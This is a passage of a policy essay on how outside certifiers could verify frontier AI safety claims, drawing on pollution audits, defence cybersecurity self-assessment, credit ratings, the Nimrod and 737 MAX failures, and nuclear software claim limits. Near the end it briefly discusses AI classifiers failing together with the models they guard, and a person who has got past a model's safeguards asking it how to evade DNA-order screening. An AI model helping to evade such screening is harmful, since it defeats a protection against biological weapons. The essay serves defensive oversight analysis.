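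Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings were within the limit, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. For a regulator who knew these figures, a favourable report raised the chance that a reading was truly within the limit only from 56% to about 66%, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. Under the new arrangement, the same calculation gives a rise from about 62% to 92%.

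The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Under it, 39% of particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and these firms reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms volunteering. Honest error can't explain the difference either, because a firm with poor instruments would have made the same mistakes under both arrangements. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had fabricated data.

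Plants in the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is consistent with the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

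Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when their readings are back-checked. An auditor who earns a good fixed fee can still take bribes if nobody checks the readings.

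That dependence is a problem for AI certification. A second team can repeat a pollution reading ten days later, but nobody can go back and measure whether a model's chance of helping to cause a catastrophe was negligible, so no one can pay certifiers for accuracy on that question. Someone other than the developer could still choose and pay the certifier, as *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes to do through a common fund. This would remove one motive for leniency, but the Gujarat results don't show how much it would achieve without back-checks.

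Back-checks could still cover the work that supports an AI certificate. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's evaluations, or repeat its attack on the model's safeguards, and compare the results. In the decision model, this raises the chance of exposing a false claim. It would catch an auditor who invented results or barely tried, but it would miss a dangerous skill that neither team elicited. Two teams that use the same methods may well miss the same things.

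### Defence contractors who graded themselves

American defence contractors have mostly assessed their own computer security, whereas Gujarat's regulator at least received reports from someone other than the plant. *The CMMC Phase II Suspension* (Verna, 2026) explains that contractors handling certain sensitive but unclassified information must maintain 110 security controls listed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls cover matters such as who can get into a system and what records it keeps. Each contractor grades itself and files the score with the Pentagon.

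Someone with access to a contractor's systems can check most of its security claims before a breach occurs. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the Justice Department's allegations against two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The companies allegedly lacked proper security plans for the relevant systems for much of the period between January 2018 and October 2024. They also allegedly left some required controls incomplete, submitted inaccurate assessments, and stored engineering documents with a cloud provider without ensuring it met the government's security standard.

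The companies agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million. The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data. It brought the case under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly submitting false claims for government money, so the companies could be liable for what they had told the government even if no harm followed.

Other settlements have been smaller. A&O Shearman's *Defense Contractors To Pay $8.4 Million To Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2025) reports that several defence companies settled similar allegations in May 2025. The Justice Department also settled with Aero Turbine and the investment firm Gallant Capital Partners, and gave both credit for cooperating, according to its *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. The department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes a case that began with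 a whistleblower. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf, which matters when only insiders know that a score is wrong.

These cases can't show how common false scores are, because they involve only companies that somebody reported or investigated. Settlements also resolve allegations without a trial. The cases involve different kinds of error, too. A company is very unlikely to go years without noticing that it has no security plan. But deciding whether it has "fully" implemented a control often takes some judgement, and a company that needs a good score to win contracts has a reason to judge itself generously. The Act covers knowing falsehoods, which legally include those made with reckless disregard for the truth, but not sincere, careful mistakes.

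The Pentagon has been trying since 2020 to bring in outside assessors through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme. In 2021 it revised the plan, cutting the certification levels from five to three and letting many more contractors assess themselves. At the middle level of the final version, about 35% of defence companies would have needed an outside assessment every three years and only 2% could have assessed themselves, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

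The self-assessment phase began in November 2025. Outside assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended them in July, saying that the cost of compliance was driving innovative firms out of defence work (MeriTalk, *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a September memo told officials to remove outside assessments from contracts and keep the self-assessments. It also covers a congressional hearing on 18 November, where the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes.

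The Pentagon's review received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force in charge outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October. In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), 78% of respondents had obtained a CMMC certificate or were still working towards one. The survey came from Redspin, which has its own CMMC assessors and therefore an interest in the result.

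CMMC would have improved on self-assessment, but contractors would still have paid their own assessors, which is one of the things the Gujarat experiment changed. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, criticises the programme for a different reason: it relies too much on assessments at a single point in time. This would be a worse problem for AI models, since a developer may replace a model several times in three years.

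The legal remedy should carry over quite well to claims about what an AI developer did, such as how long outsiders attacked a model, because investigators can check them. It carries over badly to claims that a model meets the threshold of negligible risk, because a prosecutor would have to show that the risk was not negligible and that the company knew this or recklessly ignored signs of it.

Computer security has a similar gap. The 110 controls are a proxy for keeping spies out, and a contractor could truthfully report meeting all 110 and still lose its data to a skilled attacker. The Pentagon can verify the controls because it did not ask contractors to attest that no foreign intelligence service could ever break in. RAND's upper security levels come much closer to requiring that guarantee.

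### Credit ratings of mortgage securities

Before the crash of 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade how likely the securities were to pay out. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, writes that if an agency's employee thought a security did not deserve AAA, the highest grade, the bank would take it to a more compliant competitor. In his view, the agencies had little reason to resist, because the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately.

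But ratings can be badly wrong without any pressure from clients. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages and sells the safest slice, which loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. Each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance that more than 20 default is about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

Now suppose house prices slump in one period out of ten. Each borrower has a 37% chance of defaulting during a slump and a 7% chance otherwise, so the average is still 10%. The slice almost always loses money in a slump and almost never does in normal times, so its overall chance of a loss is about 10%, more than a hundred times what the first calculation gave.

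An analyst who assumed independence would get the first answer, and could not detect the mistake using data from years without a slump. It is an easy mistake to make honestly, but it also benefits an agency that wants the bank's business, since checking the assumption could only make the rating worse. We can't tell from the size of the error how much of it was due to the fee.

Better evidence comes from comparing people who assessed the same debts under different incentives. Duflo and colleagues cite two such studies from 2011. In one, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. A modelling mistake shared by both agencies would not explain that pattern. However, the study covered ratings of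 companies, so it is weaker evidence about mortgage securities.

Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of *collateralised debt obligations*, which are securities made by pooling other debts. One team considered business interests when working on ratings, while another monitored ratings internally. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than it used in some of its ratings. That fits motivated judgement better than honest ignorance, although the first team may have believed its own numbers.

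Neither study shows how much of the failure was due to the way agencies were paid. The monitoring team could have been more accurate than its colleagues and still far too optimistic, because both might have used similar assumptions about house prices. Paying agencies differently would have helped reduce bias caused by payment but done little to correct those assumptions.

The ratings could eventually be checked against outcomes, because each security either paid its investors or defaulted. One default can't refute a rating, since securities with a one-in-1,200 chance of default will occasionally default, but when large numbers of AAA securities default together, their ratings were clearly wrong. Nobody will ever have a comparable record for catastrophic AI risk. There are few frontier models, developers replace them quickly, and a single failure could be the catastrophe that the certificate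 was supposed to rule out.

Scholl points out that building buyers usually want strict fire rules because their own building may burn, whereas customers who buy access to an AI model bear only part of the harm it could do. Some of those customers may therefore prefer a developer whose certifier requires less. Mortgage investors got poor ratings even though their own money was at risk, so it would be optimistic to expect AI customers to demand better ones.

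The comparison of two teams may be the most useful part of this case for AI. A regulator could ask an auditor for two estimates of the same risk, one from the people who deal with the developer and one from colleagues who don't, and look for a consistent gap. This would work even if nobody ever learned the true risk. But a gap would only suggest that one team was biased, and without one, both teams could still be wrong.

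### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, wrote about the accident again after becoming a judge, in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

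A few years earlier, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. They were supposed to identify the hazards that could destroy a Nimrod and show that each was under control. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces the main findings of the October 2009 review. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", so it had resolved at most 30%. The review concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

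Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will treat the analysis as paperwork, which is how the review described the work on this safety case. They will see an open hazard as a form to fill in, whereas someone unsure about the aircraft would have seen a reason to inspect the pipe.

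Thirty good years are evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the fleet had never had a fatal fire in that time, an observer with no other information would calculate, using the formula from Littlewood and Strigini, a 3% chance of losing an aircraft and its crew to one in the next year. That estimate is generous because it treats old aircraft as being as safe as new ones. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recalls a similar point in the review, that an analysis of past incidents alone could have made the space shuttle Challenger look safe the day before it broke up, or the Piper Alpha oil platform look safe the day before it exploded.

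The review described the making of the safety case as a story of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. An incompetent engineer can make an honest error, while a cynical one may know that the document is worthless. The complacency is closest to motivated judgement, although the motive may have been little more than a wish to finish a tedious job whose answer everyone thought they knew. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

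Gujarat's reforms might not have helped much here. Assigning the adviser at random and paying it from a central pool would have made it more independent of the people it was advising, but it might still have believed that the aircraft was safe. Even an honest reviewer who shares that belief may not ask why so many hazards remain open.

The Nimrod is the closest of the four cases to frontier AI because the accident exposed one hazard, but safe flights could never have ruled out every hazard. But the worst defect of the safety case was visible before the accident. Anyone who counted the open and unclassified hazards could see that the document did not support its conclusion, even without knowing whether the aircraft was dangerous. A certifier can check an AI safety case in the same way, even if the threshold cannot be verified.

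The "safe anyway" assumption also has a counterpart in AI. Anthropic and METR have both relied partly on good records when judging the risks from Claude models, which is reasonable because neither relied on the record alone. But a Nimrod in its thirtieth year was much the same aircraft as in its first, while AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. An AI model's good record therefore goes out of date faster than an aircraft's, and it may be least informative about the new abilities that make the next model dangerous.

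More documentation does not necessarily improve safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes how the review attacked documents that gave an impression of safety without improving it. The review recommended "risk cases" that would be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the danger and written in-house. Karnofsky prefers Anthropic's Risk Reports to safety cases for a similar reason. In-house authors know the system best but are also the most likely to share its developers' assumptions, so an outsider still needs to read what they write.

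## Limiting the claim and certifying the process: aircraft and reactors

Although paperwork did not make the Nimrod safe, regulators of airliners and nuclear reactors still depend on it for some of their strictest requirements, because no practical test can confirm the reliability they ask for. Aircraft regulators examine how a manufacturer developed its software but do not assign it a failure rate. British nuclear regulators accept claimed failure rates for software, but only down to a limit, and they expect something other than software to provide the rest of the protection.

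### Where one in a billion came from

American and European rules require any catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of one type. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines this numerically as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

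The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted all the systems of a new aircraft together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which they found impractical. They therefore assumed that an airliner has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

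10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, gives the same derivation in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and admits that the regulators assumed the 100 conditions "arbitrarily". If an airliner had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident every million hours, which is the rate the British started with for accidents from all causes.

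*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) derives the same figure from the verbal definition. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. If it has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and none is expected to occur in that time, the limit for each is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even with every condition at this limit, the fleet would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophic failure, and the chance would be higher for a larger fleet. Most conditions are presumably well below the limit, and the FAA warns that its probability values are not accident-rate goals.

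For hardware, manufacturers can often support such a figure by multiplying the measured failure rates of independent parts. But regulators also require that, with rare exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. When a catastrophe needs two failures and one of them can stay hidden for several flights, the hidden one must have no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of being present. In one of the FAA's worked examples, the combined probability of a hidden fault and a second failure is exactly one in a billion, but the design still doesn't comply because the hidden fault has a four-in-1,000 chance of being present.

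The FAA exempts certain cabin safety equipment from its probability rule because nobody can work out how likely each kind of emergency evacuation is. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Manufacturers can show that they meet these requirements without having to guess a probability and certify it.

### Software levels in place of a failure rate

Software fails because of mistakes in its design, not because it wears out. A mistake causes a failure whenever the circumstances that expose it arise, so the failure rate depends on how often they arise. That is hard to estimate for a mistake nobody has found.

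Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program whose only fault is that it can't handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information would give it an even chance of lasting another 35,040 hours, but it would fail the next day.

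The FAA accepts that testing every possible state of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, so it allows manufacturers to rely on *development assurance* instead. EASA defines this as planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The manufacturer sets the software's level according to the worst thing that could happen if the software went wrong. The counts of objectives below come from Rushby and apply to the previous edition, DO-178B.

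| Worst effect of a failure | Highest permitted probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |

DO-178C has 71 objectives at Level A, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. For many of these objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

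In DO-178B, the one objective that separated Level A from Level B concerned how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in the code. Suppose an aircraft should deploy its ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help it stop, only when the left and right landing gear both carry weight. At Level B, the tests must make this decision come out both true and false. Two tests are enough, one with weight on both sides and one with weight on neither. Code that mistakenly used "or" instead of "and" would pass both. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they would include weight on one side only, and the mistaken code would fail.

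These tests check the code against its requirement, but the requirement itself may be wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because a requirement much like this one delayed its spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear struts registered weight. Level A tests would have passed the code because it met that requirement.

DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, but regulators use the levels alongside the probabilities in the table. This puzzled Rushby, who asked why eight extra objectives should lower the failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷, and why one more kind of testing should lower it to 10⁻⁹.

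### What thirty years of service can support

Rushby's answer uses an idea of Bev Littlewood's. All this checking aims to make software correct, so it is better evidence that a program has no faults at all than that it fails at some particular rate. The two are connected:

P(failure) = P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect).

Suppose an assessor is 99.9% confident that a program is perfect, and believes that if it isn't, it fails at most once in a million hours. Multiplying the 0.1% chance that it is imperfect by that failure rate gives at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. On this view, Level A work supports a lower failure rate than Level B work because it gives more reason to believe the program is perfect. However, a program only counts as perfect if its requirements are also right, and the assessor still needs grounds for the 99.9% confidence.

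Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that good development practice is evidence for perfection, not for a particular failure rate. But they found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help. For example, the industry could have recorded how often a property "proved" true of a program later turned out to be false, but nobody was collecting those figures.

The strongest evidence that the process works is the service record. Daniels and Tudor report that there were 27,012 commercial jets in service in 2021. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not ascribed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to DO-178B software failing to carry out its requirements. (Tudor's company sells software verification tools, but this claim would be easy to refute if it were false.)

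The record can support a fairly strong bound. If aircraft with such software have flown a billion hours (a round figure for illustration) without this kind of accident, the formula for clean tests gives 95% confidence that all the software on an aircraft together causes fewer than three such accidents per billion hours. The rate for a single failure condition would be lower still. But this bound is an average over past programs, and it applies to a new one only if its developers work in much the same way on much the same kind of problem. The regulators who certified the first of those programs also had no such record to use. Littlewood and Strigini had predicted in 1993 that nobody would know whether such software had reached its target until it had been in use for a very long time.

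A good safety record doesn't show which practices produced it. Airliner manufacturers also reuse proven designs, build in backups and study accident reports, and pilots save some flights when equipment fails. No airline has flown a comparison group of aircraft whose flight-control software met only Level D, so it is unclear whether all 71 objectives matter or a dozen of them account for nearly all of the safety benefit.

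Daniels and Tudor think the record shows that the process has been sufficient. Eleven years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini complained that people were using their argument that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ to conclude that it must be right to certify without demonstrating it. They replied that we still have to ask which practices give the most confidence, and that we can't answer this without trying to estimate the chance of failure. The record justifies a good deal of trust in the next ordinary airliner, but it is much less useful for deciding which parts of the process another industry should copy.

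### The 737 MAX

Daniels and Tudor's claim about the record is also narrower than it sounds, because it leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous. These include the Warsaw accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled at steep angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In both accidents the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

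Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the activation and counteract it within about four seconds. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so if Boeing had expected some crews to lose control, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

Suppose that the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and that pilots cope 99 times out of 100. The aircraft would crash from this cause about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the limit for a catastrophic condition allows.

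Boeing had some evidence against its assumption. Congressional investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. American accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Those alarms would have made the problem harder for pilots to recognise.

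The FAA might have caught this, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and it had delegated much of the MCAS review to Boeing. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail. An international panel of regulators later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. Delegating meant the FAA needed far fewer staff, but the people who worked most closely with the assumption were employed by the company that benefited from it.

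Congress tightened the rules in 2020, and the FAA's current guidance accordingly emphasises that manufacturers should document how quickly pilots must respond to failures. Manufacturers should also verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time, and change the system if not. But the FAA still does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of a crew error. If a response looks recognisable and manageable, the safety analysis may assume that the crew carries it out. Some of the calculations behind "extremely improbable" therefore still depend on an unquantified judgement about how crews will behave.

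AI safety cases also contain assumptions of this kind, for example that staff will notice an alarming log entry or that someone will shut a model down in time. A developer can test these assumptions by staging the event without warning, along with the other alarms that would be going off, and timing the response.

### Britain's limit on software claims

Nuclear regulators in Britain instead use a *claim limit*, the highest reliability they will accept for a type of system, however good the evidence. For a computer-based system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, the limit has generally been about one failure in 10,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act).

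Littlewood and Strigini are right that statistics sets no universal limit of this kind, but a fixed limit has advantages as a regulator's rule. If the regulator gives no credit for claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, the developer gains nothing by making them, and the regulator doesn't have to argue over each new piece of evidence. The drawback is that a system that fails once in a million demands gets no more credit than one that fails once in ten thousand, so the designer must pay for protection the plant may not need.

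The best-known British case is Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk whose main protection system depends on software. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) reports that the system was originally required to fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. People doubted that anyone could demonstrate this. Analysts re-examined the safety case for the whole reactor and found that one in 1,000 would be enough.

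The analysts could require less of this system because they had found that the rest of the plant provided enough protection for the reactor to meet the same overall safety requirement.

The lower figure was also far easier to test. Demonstrating it at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure, compared with 46,000 for the original figure. Rushby considers this kind of testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 and notes that engineers have used it on a reactor's protection system. The regulator also wanted evidence that the supplier had developed the Sizewell B software to a high standard and, separately, that independent specialists had examined the finished product.

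Outside nuclear power, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each level has one range of failure rates for systems that act on demand and another for systems that work continuously. An annex lists how much failure-free use existing software needs to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures, given here for 95% confidence.

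| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |

New software has no such history, so IEC 61508 also recommends development practices that get stricter with each level. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that engineers using the standard still didn't agree on what reliability they could claim from following a given level's practices. One SIL 3 program might have handled 30,000 demands without a failure, while the only evidence for another might be that its developers followed the recommended practices. A buyer can't tell from the label how different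 the evidence is.

### Two systems that fail together

Sizewell B's protection as a whole had a much stricter target than its software, at one failure in 10 million demands. Testing for that directly would take about 30 million demands without a failure. But the reactor also has a second protection system, which is hardwired and contains no software. Suppose the software system fails once in 10,000 demands and the hardwired one once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

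10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

With the relaxed figure of 10⁻³ for the software, the hardwired system would have to reach 10⁻⁴ to give the same product.

The multiplication works only if the demands on which one system fails are no harder than usual for the other. Suppose instead that 1% of demands are difficult and neither system ever fails on the rest. On the difficult ones, the software fails 1% of the time and the hardwired system 10% of the time. Their overall failure rates are still 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but both now fail together on one demand in 100,000, a hundred times more often than the multiplication predicts. In the worst case, the hardwired system fails every time the software does, so it adds no protection.

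Testing for independence directly would save no effort. The tester would have to show that the hardwired system fails on at most one in 1,000 of the demands on which the software fails. That would take about 3,000 software failures, with the hardwired system working every time. Since the software fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting 3,000 failures would take 30 million demands, the same number as before.

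In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at two universities had written them separately from one specification. The programs were good, and six never failed, but the others failed often enough to show that their failures were not independent. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict, and as many as eight failed together on a few inputs. Programmers who had never spoken to each other tended to make mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

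Separate versions can still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who found that a majority vote among three programs was on average five to nine times more reliable than one program. If the three programs failed independently, each once in 1,000 runs, the vote would be more than 300 times more reliable. Adding versions doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification, because every programmer works from the same one.

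Aircraft regulators disagree about what to do with this. At a meeting that either Daniels or Tudor attended, EASA said it would not accept development assurance and quality assurance alone as protection against a shared fault that could disable all the flight controls. EASA does not insist on separately written software, but it does want some independence. Daniels and Tudor reply that EASA's position depends on a draft document never formally issued and on research that doesn't support it. They are probably right that the research doesn't quantify the benefit of diversity, but EASA doesn't need a figure to think it unwise to rely on one team's work for an aircraft's safety.

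The two systems at Sizewell B differ from each other much more than two student programs do. The second can't contain the same software bug as the first because it has no software. Both could still fail together if their designs rest on the same wrong assumption about how the reactor behaves in an emergency, or if a maintenance crew makes the same mistake on both.

Rushby describes another arrangement, common on aircraft, in which a complex program does the work and a much simpler one monitors it for unsafe behaviour. He multiplies the failure rate of the complex program by the probability that the monitor has any fault at all, rather than by the monitor's failure rate. If the complex program fails once in 100,000 hours and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. This avoids the problem of difficult demands, because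 a perfect monitor handles those too. But the monitor has to be simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect, and the assessor must allow for misunderstandings that affect both programs.

When Littlewood and Strigini looked back in 2011, a proposed British version of the EPR, a French-designed reactor, required a protection system that would fail on no more than one demand in a billion. This was a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B, and they found the trend discouraging. The nuclear regulator had already objected to how heavily the design relied on computers, and the developers had agreed to add a non-computerized backup system.

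### A component with no backup

A reactor's pressure vessel can't have a backup. It is a thick steel container that holds the fuel and the cooling water, and if it burst, the emergency systems might not be able to keep the fuel cool. British engineers therefore have to argue that the vessel is so unlikely to burst that the plant needs no protection against it, which is called an *incredibility of failure* argument.

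The service record can't establish this. Even 20,000 vessel-years without a burst would support only a claim of less than one burst in about 7,000 years, at 95% confidence. A claim of one in 10 million years would take 30 million vessel-years. Instead, the argument has several parts that are meant to stand up separately:

- good design, materials and manufacture
- a pressure test well above normal working conditions
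- calculations of how large a crack would have to be before the vessel failed
- regular inspection, to find cracks long before they reach that size

If the calculations are wrong, inspectors may still find the crack, and if they miss it, the vessel may still be strong enough to tolerate it. Calling vessel failure "incredible" is still a judgement by people who have read the evidence, and nobody has measured the failure rate. But it is far better founded than most such judgements, because metallurgists understand how steel cracks, and cracks usually grow slowly.

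The argument also depends on inspectors finding the cracks that exist, and they sometimes miss them. Before Sizewell B opened, its inspectors had to show at an independent centre that they could find deliberate defects in steel blocks without being told where they were. An AI certifier could similarly train a dangerous skill into a test model, hide it, and measure how often evaluators find it. That would give some idea of how much to conclude when the same evaluators find nothing in a real model, although a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than one that developed in training.

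### What frontier AI has and lacks

The aviation industry took decades to build a record for one way of making software, while a frontier model may be in use for only months before a newer one replaces it. An aircraft manufacturer may rely on an older system's record, but the FAA expects it to identify how the new system differs and to explain why the record still applies. AI developers also cite experience with earlier models, but they usually can't give a comparable list of differences because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line.

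For the same reason, DO-178C does not transfer well. Its objectives connect each requirement to particular code, but no line of code makes a trained model refuse to help with a weapon. An auditor can still check the process around the model, such as whether the developer tested the version it released, logged every failure, and had someone outside the team review the results. Passing these checks supports the claim that the developer worked carefully, but it is weak evidence that the model has no dangerous behaviour, because nobody yet knows which of these practices prevent it.

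AI developers publish many rule-outs. If they also recorded how often later work overturned one, certifiers would eventually learn how reliable a rule-out from a given kind of evaluation is. The software industry largely failed to gather comparable evidence.

Accident reporting is also weaker for AI than for aviation. Airlines and manufacturers report failures to regulators, and independent investigators examine crashes and publish the causes. It took two crashes to expose the assumption about MCAS, but regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second. AI developers disclose some incidents, but few outsiders can examine the logs. A model's role in an attack may also never become known, because the attacker has a strong incentive to hide it.

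Frontier AI has separate layers of protection, such as classifiers, but these are often trained models too and may fail on the same prompts as the model they guard. A better backup against biological weapons might be screening by companies that make DNA to order, since they can check orders for dangerous sequences without depending on the AI developer. But a person who has got past a model's safeguards could ask the model how to get past the screening too. The chance of both layers failing would then be higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

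The largest difference may be that many of the thresholds for frontier AI concern people who are trying to cause harm. They can look for a system's weak points and choose what demands to place on it, whereas gusts and pump failures aren't deliberate. EASA counts bird strikes, icing and cabin fires among the outside events that an aircraft's designers must consider, but it leaves out sabotage.

Claim limits carry over to AI better than the numbers do. A certifier could announce in advance that attack testing, however extensive, can support only a modest claim, such as that attackers with a given amount of skill and time are unlikely to succeed. To make a stronger claim, the developer would need protection that the certifier can examine separately. The developer would then gain nothing by describing the same tests in bolder terms.

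At Sizewell B, the limit was workable because analysts knew what the whole plant required and could look for the missing protection elsewhere. Nobody has divided "negligible" AI risk among layers of protection in this way, and for some risks there may be no second layer. A claim limit would reveal that gap but would not supply the missing protection. For systems whose requirements cannot be demonstrated, Littlewood and Strigini described two honest options. Society can choose not to deploy them, or it can set a less demanding requirement, at least for the first years of use, and treat accepting the remaining risk as a political decision.

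## Extrapolating, changing the standard of proof and redefining zero: sterile products, nuclear waste and food additives

Regulators of sterile products and nuclear waste could hardly refuse to certify, because hospitals need sterile needles and the waste from nuclear weapons already exists. Like aircraft regulators, they rely on process assurance, but they have also found other ways to deal with requirements that nobody can test. Makers of sterile products extrapolate a measured trend far beyond the range of any test. American regulators changed the standard of proof for nuclear waste. The law on food additives allowed no cancer-causing additives, and regulators tried to redefine zero as a very small number.

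### Sterile products

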